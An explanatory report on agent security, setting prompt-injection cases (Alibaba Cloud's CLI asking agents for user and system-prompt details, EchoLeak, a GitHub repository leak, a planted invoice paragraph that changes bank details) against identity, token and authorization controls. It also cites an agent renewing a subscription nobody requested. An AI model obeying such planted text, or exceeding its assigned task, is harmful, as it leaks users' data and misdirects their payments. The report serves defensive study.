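In all three cases so far, an outsider either stole a credential or planted text where strangers can write. In December 2026 a Chinese developer found that a known, authenticated supplier could send planted instructions too, so limiting an agent to material from such suppliers would not be enough to keep it safe.

The developer had an agent making routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began returning a long error message written for AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The message told the agent to send back the computer's login name, the developer's email address for code changes, the public network address, and the agent's own name, model, task, instructions and list of tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI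 schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that the message threatened to refuse further requests and promised to unlock them if the agent complied.

The developer supplied none of this and tried to find where the message came from. The developer used a separate program to make the same request and check the server's certificate, the credential a server uses to prove its identity. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and the developer's computer had no extra certificate that would let someone intercept the traffic. The developer ran these checks on one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. But Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It said on the Chinese platform Weibo that an agent's very frequent calls had triggered an anti-abuse measure, and that it would use the details only for security.

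A supplier can refuse requests it considers abusive, but that gives it no authority over the files on a customer's computer. Here, the supplier tried to use the agent's access to those files. Authenticating the supplier couldn't prevent this, because the certificate correctly identified Alibaba Cloud as the sender but didn't establish whether the developer's agent should obey the text.

The agent's cloud permissions didn't matter much either. Cornelißen reports that the message came back even when the request carried no access key, and the information requested in it was on the developer's side. Restrictions on the computer would have helped more. If the agent had run under its own login, without the developer's settings, it would have had less personal information to give away. It could still have revealed its task, instructions and tools, since all three are in the model's input.

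Cornelißen recommends short-lived cloud credentials with narrow permissions, and keeping secrets out of the settings that an agent can read. This is sound advice because the next such message might ask for keys. A list of approved network destinations would not have helped against this one, because the return address was on Alibaba Cloud's own domain.

For the same reason, a log that recorded only destinations would have shown the agent contacting its usual supplier. Cornelißen advises customers to find out whether an agent complied by first searching its transcripts, the computer's command history and any network proxy logs from late November onwards for distinctive terms in the message. If they find any, they should check whether the agent then read local settings and sent something back.

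Nobody has shown that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data or explained why a single request triggered a measure aimed at frequent calls. Cornelißen also notes that another company's system had served the same text to an AI testing tool belonging to James Kettle, a security researcher at PortSwigger, who published it about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble started. Nobody has confirmed a connection. Alibaba Cloud promised that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of abuse and would stop returning its countermeasures as prompts. Its customers have no technical notice confirming the change.

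### Reading the controls against the cases

The Drift theft is the only one of the four with confirmed victims. EchoLeak and the GitHub case were demonstrations by researchers, and the Alibaba Cloud messages went to a real customer without any known loss. The lack of other known victims is weak reassurance, because the ordinary logs would have shown so little. Criminals have started trying prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that the security company Zscaler had found two live campaigns that hid instructions for agents in web pages. In one, the attackers posed as publishers of software documentation to run a payment scam.

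The table shows the result of replaying each incident with each control in place. "No effect" means the attacker's steps would still have succeeded and the loss would have been just as large.

| Control | Salesloft Drift | EchoLeak | GitHub | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret storage | Stops it, if the tokens stay out of reach | No effect | No effect | No effect on the details requested |
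| Rotation | Limits it, if frequent | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived tokens | Limit it, if refresh tokens expire too | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tokens bound to their holder | Stop it, unless the thief also has the key | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Separate identity per agent | Helps with tracing and revocation | Clearer logs at most | Shows that the agent acted, not the user | Less personal data to disclose, if the agent has its own login |
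| Least privilege | Reduces the data stolen | Reduces the data exposed, at the cost of the employee's own access | Prevents the leak, if the token covers only the public repository | No effect through cloud permissions; limits on local files help |
| Access logs | Reveal the theft | Show permitted reading | Show permitted actions without their cause | Show little; the agent's transcript shows more |

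The first four rows depend only on whether anyone other than the rightful holder used the credential. In the Drift case someone did, and all four controls could have helped. In the other three cases the agent used its own access throughout. An investigator can therefore fill in more than half the table for a new incident by finding out who presented the credential.

Some incidents will need to be traced twice because they begin with prompt injection and end with ordinary theft. Planted text might lead an agent to reveal a token, which the attacker then uses directly. GitHub's secret scanning addresses this danger. Keeping the token out of the model's input would prevent the disclosure, and rotating or binding the token would limit what the thief could do with it.

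The least-privilege row varies most because the control's value depends on the task. The GitHub user wanted help with public issues, so the agent could have done the whole job without access to anything private. Copilot's user wanted an answer drawn from internal documents, so any token that allowed the answer also had to give the model access to those documents. Whether narrower permissions would fix an incident therefore depends partly on whether the agent could still have done what its user asked.

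The invoice agent is closer to the GitHub case. It doesn't need permission to change bank details in order to pay an ordinary invoice. If the company removed that permission, the finance system would reject the attacker's change whatever the grey paragraph said, but the accounts team would have to go back to entering new details by hand. If the company keeps the permission, its access log will record a genuine service account making a permitted change. To find out why the agent made the change, someone would need to know which invoice it had just read.

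## Writing a threat model for an agent that reads untrusted text

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what access they would need and what harm they could do. For the billing service, the threat model can focus on people who might steal the credential or alter the code, both of which require access that the company controls.

An agent adds a much larger group of potential attackers, because anyone can email an invoice without an account or credential on the system. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it and word it well enough for the model to follow. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume that the attacker has any access to the model, because the attack works through the model's inputs. The threat model therefore has to cover who can write to those inputs before it covers who can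 log in.

A threat model should cover known parties as well as strangers. The threats in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, include logged-in users who ask for more than they are allowed, tool providers who misdescribe their tools, and insiders who grant an agent too much access. When several agents work together, a compromised one can also mislead the others.

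### One graph for authority, another for content

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs of an agent system. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who gave it to them. It typically runs from a human user to the organisation that set up the agent, then to the agent, any helper agents and the tools. Each step should pass on the same authority or less. The provenance graph records where instructions, documents, stored notes and tool results came from and where they can go.

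In the invoice agent's delegation graph, the accounts team's authority passes through the company's set-up to the agent, which uses it on the mailbox and the finance system. Every link is legitimate. The attacker appears only in the provenance graph, where a path runs from anyone who knows the mailbox's address, through the mailbox and the model's input, to the change of bank details.

A tool endpoint, the system that a tool call reaches, appears in both graphs. The mailbox is in the delegation graph as a system the agent is allowed to read, and in the provenance graph as a source of strangers' text. The finance system also has two roles, because it accepts changes to supplier records and later returns those records to the model as input.

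Identity controls use only the delegation graph, which determines what authority is available for a tool call. Surapani and colleagues want each decision about a call to also use the provenance graph, to determine whether the content behind the call should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority.

In the paper's own example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only limit on the job. The finance agent's credential is valid, so the payment goes through. An administrator could find this fault from the delegation graph alone, because a read-only job has turned into permission to pay. The invented company's delegation graph has no such fault, because the company deliberately let its agent change bank details.

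### Missing permissions and unrequested actions

Siu and colleagues precisely define two different ways an agent can misuse its authority. In simplified notation, R is a list of permissions, where (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access or influence y. Auth is the set of sources the system has authenticated at that moment, such as a logged-in user. H is 1 if an action is judged to serve the task the user set, and 0 if not.

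In a missing-permission failure, an authenticated user asks for something that the agent may access and the user may not:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures using its own permissions. Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for this kind of case, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Hardy's compiler fits this definition because the user had no right to overwrite the billing file. So does the case in which a patient asked Quarkslab's medical assistant for another patient's records.

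In an unrequested action, the user has the permission but never asked the agent to use it that way. Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection covers most of this. It applies when, for at least one source s of an instruction that the agent followed:

s ∉ Auth and H(action) = 0

Their definition requires that the instruction came from someone the system hadn't authenticated and that the action does not serve the user's task. It doesn't mention the user's own permission. Adding the condition (user, target) ∈ R, meaning that the user is allowed to access the target, distinguishes this case from one where the user lacks permission. The GitHub demonstration meets all three conditions. A stranger's text led the agent to open private repositories that the user was entitled to read, although the user had asked only about public issues.

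Both parts of the original definition are needed. A recipe that says to bake at 350°F is an instruction from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves a user who wants to cook the dish. An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker or any outside instructions. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

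A missing permission is much easier to detect than an unrequested action. Ordinary code can check for one by looking up two entries in a list, provided it knows which user is behind the request. To detect an unrequested action, a checker has to know which text led to the call, who wrote that text and what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues call the functions that would supply these answers oracles, because the functions define the information needed without assuming that anyone can produce it. Tracing an action back to its cause inside a model is an open research problem. The definition also requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a text influenced an action, but influence is a matter of degree.

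Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that is ordering ingredients when it finds an instruction on the recipe page to use a particular payment card. They count obeying as a violation even though completing the purchase serves the task, because only the user should choose how to pay. But under their combined formula, an instruction from an unauthenticated source passes the source check whenever the action serves the task, so this one would pass. The grey paragraph in the invoice attack raises the same problem, because updating bank details is part of the agent's job and a reasonable judge could set H to 1.

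The formula also requires every source of a value to have permission to influence the place where the value goes. The company could record that invoice senders may influence payments but not the bank details on file. The attacker's account number would then fail this condition, however anyone interpreted the task. A threat model should therefore state who may supply each important argument, as well as which tools the agent may use.

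### The invoice agent's inputs, tools and paths

Nobody can reliably tell which text caused a tool call, so the safe assumption is that any text in the model's input could have. Writing the threat model is therefore laborious but fairly mechanical.

A threat model starts with a list of everything the agent reads, including tool descriptions, error messages and notes from earlier sessions, and who can write to each input. An input deserves only as much trust as the least trusted person who can write to it. In the invoice agent's case, only the company can write the standing instructions. The supplier records deserve less trust, even though the accounts team created them, because the agent can edit the bank details in them, and so can anyone who can steer the agent.

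The threat model should next list what each tool can do and which of its arguments the model chooses. The list should include read-only tools, because nobody can undo a disclosure. OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect. It also proposes working out the "maximum completed effect", the most serious result the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to decide.

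The last step is to trace which inputs can influence which tools. The trace should start with every input connected to every tool, and a connection should be removed only where something outside the model, such as ordinary code, blocks it. A line in the standing instructions telling the model to ignore requests in invoices is not enough to remove a connection. The results of tool calls need tracing too, because one call may write a record that the agent reads the following week.

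The table applies these steps to the invoice agent. It leaves out the standing instructions, which no outsider can write.

| Input | Who can write to it | Tools on the path | Worst result | Current limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and attached invoices | Anyone who knows the mailbox's address | Change bank details | The supplier's later payments go to the attacker | None |
| Emails and attached invoices | Anyone who knows the mailbox's address | Schedule payment | The company pays a false or inflated invoice | £20,000 per payment, to the account on file |
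| Emails and attached invoices | Anyone who knows the mailbox's address | Look up supplier, then send mail | Details of up to 3,000 suppliers reach the attacker | None |
| Emails and attached invoices | Anyone who knows the mailbox's address | Send mail | Suppliers receive fraudulent messages from the company's own address | None |
| Supplier records | The accounts team, and anyone who can steer the agent | Schedule payment | A genuine invoice leads to a payment to the attacker | £20,000 per payment |
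| Tool descriptions, results and error messages | Whoever runs the mail and finance software | Any | Any of the above | As above |

The path through the supplier records is the most dangerous. A false invoice in a real supplier's name would normally send extra money to that supplier, but if the attacker has already changed the account on file, the money goes to the attacker. The payment may come weeks after the fraudulent email, and by then the agent may be reading only an honest invoice and the company's own records. Siu and colleagues describe a similar delay in memory poisoning, where an attacker's text enters an agent's stored notes and misleads it in a later session. The supplier record can have this effect even if the agent keeps no notes.

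The payment limit is also weaker than it appears, because it applies to each payment separately. If all 200 invoices on an ordinary day led to payments at the limit, the agent would pay out £4 million without needing anyone's approval. A limit on the daily total and a delay before the agent can pay into a newly changed account would each reduce the maximum completed effect.

The company needs to redo the table whenever the agent's tools change. Surapani and colleagues point out that a new tool, or a new description of an old one, can let an agent do more even though its code hasn't changed. They recommend requiring fresh approval for both.

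### Two quick tests

Many people connect an agent to new tools in a few minutes and will never draw up such a table. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) offers a shorter test. It warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it collect the data and send it to an outside address. External communication is easy to overlook because the ability to load an image or offer the user a link may be enough. In the GitHub case, one server supplied all three. The test is still in use, and Willison has filed 30 blog posts under its name, some from 2026.

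However, the test covers only data theft. The invoice agent fails because it reads strangers' emails, can look up supplier records and can send mail. Without the mail tool, it would probably pass, but the attacker could still change the bank details, because that fraud doesn't require any private data to leave the company.

In October 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, published a similar rule that also covers harmful actions. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

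- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context, so nothing from the previous session remains in the model's input. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work unsupervised. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

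The invoice agent has all three. The company could try to remove A by accepting invoices only from approved senders, but an attacker might break into a real supplier's mailbox, and the Alibaba Cloud messages came from a genuine supplier. Removing B would mean giving up payments. That leaves C, which the company could restrict by having a person confirm each payment and change of bank details, though Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without thinking.

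Meta's rule depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. Meta says that planted text will have no meaningful impact on an agent without B, and gives the example of an agent in a test environment. This is less certain in other environments. A research agent with no private data could still submit an attacker's text to public websites in the company's name, unless the company had counted its name as sensitive.

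Counting properties separately for each session can also miss untrusted text that passes from one session to another. Suppose one session reads a stranger's email and saves a summary, using A and C. A later session, with B and C, reads the summary as internal material and acts on it. By this count, each session has only two properties, but the stranger's text has reached a sensitive system. A developer who tracked the original author of all the text, as Meta recommends for an internal coding agent, would see that the later session also has A.

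Neither test covers missing access controls. An internal agent that takes requests only from logged-in employees, and reads only the company's own records, may have no untrusted text in its input. It would then pass both tests but could still show an employee everyone's salary. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege for reasons like this. Both tests are good at identifying designs that need more work, but passing them is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

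### OWASP's categories for hijacking and identity abuse

Anyone who reports a threat model will probably have to use standard categories. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security flaws, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. It separates agent goal hijack (ASI01) from identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives EchoLeak as an example of ASI01. For ASI03, it describes leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

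*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, describes a hijacked agent as one steered "toward someone else's objectives". ASI03 concerns how the agent got its authority, and applies when it inherits more than it should have. The two categories correspond roughly to unrequested actions and missing permissions.

But the slides' example of ASI03 involves both problems. A coding assistant's powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public. The crafted request could easily count as goal hijacking. The launch post puts the GitHub demonstration in yet another category, supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), although the demonstration relied on planted text much as EchoLeak did.

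ASI01 and ASI03 therefore distinguish causes better than they distinguish incidents. One way to find an incident's causes is to check whether the attack would still work without the authority the agent should never have had. EchoLeak would, because Copilot needed the employee's access to answer the question. The attack with the leaked token would fail, but it still deserves both labels because replacing the token would leave the agent just as likely to follow a stranger's request.

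The grey paragraph in the invoice belongs under agent goal hijack (ASI01). It also fits tool misuse (ASI02), which covers harmful uses of legitimate tools. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) is a poor fit, because the company deliberately gave the agent permission to change bank details and the agent didn't inherit it. A team that investigated only ASI03 might therefore find nothing wrong.

If the company asks a person to confirm each change, it also has to consider human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker has corrupted an assistant's stored notes, so the assistant assures a finance employee that a fraudulent supplier payment has passed the required checks, and the employee approves it.

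It is doubtful whether ASI01 applies if the invoice makes a false statement about a new account but gives no instruction, since the agent is still pursuing the company's goal. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the category as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or "decision path", which is broad enough to cover this case. Under the narrower wording in the slides, the false statement might not count as a hijack, though it would follow the same path from the mailbox to the bank details.

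## Setting up the agent's identity and credentials, and what this limits

The invoice agent has one credential for everything it can do, so any email it reads can lead to any of its operations. Dividing that authority is a sensible first fix, because ordinary identity products can handle most of what this requires. The Coalition for Secure AI sets out a procedure in its guide, which its steering committee approved on 20 March 2026. The Coalition wants organisations to extend their existing identity systems rather than build separate ones for agents.

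How much of the procedure an agent needs depends on what it can do and access. For a chatbot that answers questions from public pages, the Coalition accepts a narrow service account with registration, basic logging and credential rotation. The Coalition puts agents that handle money in its highest class, which requires every step below.

### A separate identity for each agent

The first step is to enter the agent in a register and give it an identity that no person or other program shares. The register records the agent's owner, version and level of risk. The Coalition also recommends a separate identity for each running copy, so that each log entry identifies a specific copy and its version.

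Many organisations don't give an agent its own identity. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their own credentials with agents as a common pattern. The systems the agent uses then can't distinguish it from the person. South (2025) criticises the same practice in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body. South wants delegation to replace this impersonation, so that an agent can show that it has a user's authority while remaining recognisable as an agent.

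The agent also has to prove its identity, or any program could claim it. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for this. A trusted service on the company's platform inspects the running program, a step called attestation, and issues it a signed identity document. The document expires quickly, and the service replaces it automatically. A finance system can use a valid document to verify which program is calling, but not whose task the program is carrying out.

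For riskier agents, the Coalition adds a signed list of the approved code and model versions, and the platform checks the running agent against it. This would catch an attacker who replaced the approved model and kept using the agent's credential. But an agent hijacked by the grey paragraph in the invoice would still pass attestation, because the planted text changes what the model reads without changing the code or the model.

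### Credentials that expire and work for one holder

The next step is to replace long-lived keys with tokens that expire quickly. The Coalition suggests a lifetime of seconds to minutes for delegated tokens, which let an agent act for a named user and record both identities. NIST points out that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them.

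The agent also needs tokens bound to it. One method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), requires the caller to sign a proof with its private key for each request, which shows that the caller holds the key.

Binding a token to an agent's identity protects the token only if an attacker can't use that identity too. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested this on a system they had built, and a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the agent's workload identity.

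Many agent systems lack far simpler protection. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, surveyed 7,973 live remote servers for the Model Context Protocol and found that more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers with OAuth, and each had at least one authentication flaw. Developers do have official advice on protecting tokens, in guidelines that NIST (2026) finalised that September.

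South notes that a long task may outlast its first short-lived token, so the agent needs a safe way to renew it. If the agent can renew its token indefinitely, it has something close to permanent access again. An invoice should take only a minute or two, so the invented company can avoid this problem.

### Acting for a named user

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes an agent's own rights, which come with its identity, from delegated rights, which it uses on someone else's behalf. OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, is a common way to obtain a delegated token:

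1. The user logs in, and the agent's application receives a token for that user.
2. The agent sends this token to the organisation's token server, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for access to a particular system.
3. The server decides whether this agent may act for this user. If so, it issues a new token, usually with a narrower scope, that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor.
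4. The target system reads both names and applies both sets of permissions.

A valid token from this exchange proves that the token server allowed this agent to act for this user within this scope. The server issued the token before the agent read the email or web page that led to its next call, so the token can't prove that the user wanted that call.

Step 4 prevents the missing-permission failure, in which an agent does something for a user who isn't allowed to do it. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, the target system accepts a call only if both permissions are on the list:

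(user, target) ∈ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

When the employee in the earlier example asks for everyone's salary, the first condition fails and the personnel database rejects the query. The wording of the request doesn't matter, because the model has no part in the decision.

The same rule does not stop an action the user never requested, because both the user and the agent have permission to take it. In the GitHub demonstration, a delegated token naming both the user and the agent would still have let the agent open the private repositories and copy out the salary.

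Even step 1 is a problem for the invoice agent, because it works through a mailbox and no user logs in. In the Coalition's invoice example, an employee in accounts payable starts a session and the agent works under that person's delegated token. The invented company could have a clerk start a batch each morning, but the clerk wouldn't have read any of the 200 invoices, so the clerk's name in the log would be very little evidence of who wanted a particular payment. If the agent used only its own rights, there would be no user's permissions to compare them with.

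South reports that an agent in a shared chat channel may serve several people with different permissions, and that no popular protocol supported this in October 2025.

### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents. If the invoice agent asked a helper for an exchange rate and gave it the full credential, anyone who hijacked the helper could pay suppliers. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends narrowing the credential's scope at every hand-over and never letting it exceed the authority of whoever delegated the work. It also recommends a maximum length for chains of agents that the organisation controls.

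Token exchange can reduce authority as agents pass it along if the token server issues a narrower token each time. With macaroons, an older type of token, any holder can add a restriction but nobody can remove one, so a macaroon's authority can only shrink as it is passed along.

Transaction tokens are a newer specification for carrying the details of the original authorization through a whole chain of calls. NIST says they are meant to help ensure that authority shrinks with each delegation. A valid token should prove to a system far down the chain what the first system authorized. In the earlier example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent with a read-only job passed a payment request to a finance agent and left out the read-only limit. If a transaction token had carried that limit, the payment system could have refused the request because of it. The token would not have shown that the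 request came from text in an invoice.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested how well agent software handles delegation. By their standard, an agent must not exceed the authority delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model produces. They drew up eight requirements, including narrowing authority at each hand-over, bound tokens, quick revocation and enforcement outside the model.

They then examined three popular toolkits for building agents, along with the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the protocol's specification. By default, none of the toolkits met any of the eight requirements. The protocol met some of them, partly because it ties each token to a particular server, but it has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another.

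Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. It issues a narrower, short-lived, bound token at each hand-over and checks the token on every tool call. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked helper with an ordinary bearer token could use all 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was in place. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

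Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of that reduction depends on how they set up the simulation. The more useful result is that a hijacked helper's reach depended on its task and didn't grow with the size of the company's systems. They haven't yet tested the broker with a live model, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

They also report that the broker blocks the confused deputy attack, which they define as using an agent's legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. The claim is true only in a limited sense, because the broker guarantees only that the agent stays within its delegated authority. If the attacker wants something that the token already permits, the broker will allow it.

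### Revocation

When something goes wrong, the organisation needs to withdraw the agent's authority quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation also cancel every token derived from it. A central service would notify the systems that accept those tokens, which would then reject them immediately.

With five-minute tokens, the agent's identity matters more than any single token, because if an administrator revokes a token but leaves the identity in place, the agent can request another. Revocation also can't undo completed actions. If the agent has already changed a supplier's bank details, someone must find the change and reverse it.

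### The invoice agent's exposure, before and after

The benefit is easy to estimate for the invoice agent, whose credential currently covers all 3,000 suppliers at all times. Suppose the company instead issues a token for each invoice, valid for five minutes and only for one payment to one supplier.

One way to combine a credential's reach and duration is to multiply the number of suppliers it covers by the number of minutes it is valid, which gives a total in supplier-minutes. The shared account covers 3,000 suppliers for all 1,440 minutes of the day, or 4,320,000 supplier-minutes. The new system issues 200 tokens a day, each covering one supplier for 5 minutes, or 1,000 supplier-minutes in total. The shared account's total is 4,320 times larger.

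| | One shared account | One token per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier records within reach | 3,000 | 1 |
| Bank details the agent can change | 3,000 | 1 |
| Total if it pays each supplier within reach once, at the limit | £60 million | £20,000 |
| How long a stolen credential works | Until someone replaces or revokes it | At most 5 minutes, and not at all without the agent's key |
| Supplier-minutes of access a day | 4,320,000 | 1,000 |
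| Fraudulent bank change on the attacker's invoice | Accepted | Accepted |

These savings depend on ordinary code choosing the supplier for each token before the model reads the invoice. If the model chose the supplier, the attacker's text in the invoice could influence the choice.

The last row comes out the same because the attacker never needed the other 2,999 suppliers. The attacker's invoice has a real supplier's name on it, so the company's code issues a token for that supplier. The model reads the grey paragraph and proposes changing the bank details. The finance system then checks the following:

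- The call comes from the registered agent, and its code and model match the approved versions.
- The agent has signed the request with its own key.
- The token is one minute old.
- The clerk who started the batch may change bank details, and so may the agent.
- The token covers this supplier, and it permits a change of bank details because the company wants the agent to handle such changes when they arrive with an invoice.

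Everything passes, and the finance system saves the attacker's account number.

The five-minute limit doesn't cap the loss either, because the new bank details stay on file after the token expires. With 200 invoices a day from 3,000 suppliers, each supplier sends one every 15 working days on average. When the supplier's next genuine invoice arrives, the company issues a new token for it and the agent pays the attacker. If nobody notices for 60 working days, that could happen four times and cost up to £80,000. The attacker could also send invoices in the names of other suppliers, and the company would issue a correct token for each.

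The Coalition for Secure AI also lets a token include an intent, such as processing an invoice, for systems to check before they allow a call. The check doesn't help much here. An attacker can influence the intent if the model supplies it. If trusted code supplies it, "process this invoice" still accurately describes the task during which the fraud takes place.

The Coalition's own invoice agent would resist this attack better, because it can read purchase orders but can't change supplier records. The invented company could likewise decide that invoice tasks don't require changing bank details, and leave that permission out of its invoice tokens. But the Coalition's sample payment rule doesn't check the account that will receive the money. It checks only the agent's role, the user's role, the amount, whether the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score. If someone had altered an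 approved supplier's account by another route, the rule would allow the payment unless the change raised the risk score.

### Agent toolkits and the values in a call

Agent toolkits seldom check whether the values in a tool call, such as an account number, are authorized. In a simulation by Mellafe Zuvic, LangChain carried out a change to a merchant's payout account by default. Mellafe Zuvic also inspected the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit of the payments company Stripe. The audit looked for a fixed check on whether the particular values in a call are allowed, made after the model proposes the call and before the code carries it out.

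All three toolkits control which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values the model passes to those tools. Developers can add such checks to any of the three. Stripe's toolkit also relies on a restricted key, which limits the kinds of operation the agent can perform. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic's audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

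How much this matters depends on how often models attempt such calls. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The planted text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task, much like the grey paragraph. In a separate payment test, where the fraud was worded as a routine finance update, two cheaper models attempted the payout in all ten trials. These results come from one researcher's own test cases, and newer models may do better, but a company processing invoices in bulk has an obvious reason to choose a cheap model.

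Mellafe Zuvic's policy check, which compares the values with a list that the model can't edit, blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was told why each earlier attempt had failed. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. An earlier version accepted an amount that wasn't a number, because the comparison with the payment limit didn't catch it.

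Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can confirm that the agent holds valid authority from the right party, and Mellafe Zuvic's check can reject a bad value in a call made with that authority. A payment system needs both, because even a perfect check of the account number could approve a call from someone using a stolen token.

### The case for fixing identity first

Some specialists think organisations should focus less on what is new about agents and more on identity work they have neglected for years. NIST argues in its August post that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades. Its examples include shared credentials, permanent keys, overly broad access and agents running under a user's account. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. NIST says the standards needed for a good start, including OAuth and SPIFFE, already exist.

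Flanagan (2026) came to a similar view in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Identifying agents was a recurring theme there, and Flanagan thought much of the discussion wasn't particularly new. Agents expose the same unresolved problems at greater speed and scale.

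Dantuluri and Sundi make a related argument that the damage a hijacked agent can do depends on what it can access, so the organisation should decide in advance how much it could do. This has an advantage over trying to detect attacks, because a token with narrow permissions limits the loss even from an attack that nobody has thought of yet. It works whether the cause is a planted instruction, a stolen token or a mistake by the model.

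The argument is convincing but incomplete. The Drift and GitHub cases support it, but an agent's reach is a poor guide to potential damage when one permitted action can cause a large loss. The company can reduce the invoice agent's reach by a factor of 4,320 and still lose £80,000 through a single supplier. A commenter on NIST's post made much the same objection: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

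NIST's post doesn't discuss prompt injection, although the agency had asked about it in February. The fourth group of questions in the concept paper by Booth and colleagues covers authorization, including least privilege, acting on a user's behalf and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Prompt injection has its own heading, the sixth, with one question about preventing it and another about limiting the harm afterwards. The separate heading suggests that NIST didn't expect answers about authorization to cover prompt injection completely, though these are questions rather than policy.

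The paper also proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from and using that record in decisions about its actions. This part of the plan is the most relevant to the invoice attack, because it could let the finance system treat an account number from a stranger's email differently from one the accounts team entered.

The planned project would build working examples with commercial products and publish a practice guide. NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a conference talk. In its response, SpruceID asked for signed authorization policies that different systems could verify independently. It also asked that when an agent needs more access, it send a request that an approver could understand without other context.

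NIST ran a separate consultation on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among those asking for distinct agent identities, scoped authorization and revocation at machine speed. Some of these organisations sell identity products, so their support for identity controls is unsurprising. The institute found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

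NIST has since released a summary of the comments on its concept paper and now accepts feedback continuously, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". In October, NIST followed the August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and others (2026). The programme entry for the talk on 10 November still described the demonstration project as planned. A company deploying an agent now will have to work from the existing standards and decide for itself which bank account numbers its agent may accept.

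## Authorizing each action against the task

A finance system that checks only identity and permissions will accept the attacker's change of bank details, because the company lets the agent make such changes. The change can be blocked only if something also compares the agent's request with the task the company assigned.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap by distinguishing operators from operations. An operator is a tool, such as "transfer money", and an operation is that tool with its arguments, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". OAuth scopes cover operators, so a user who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers in general, and the bank never learns the intended amount or recipient.

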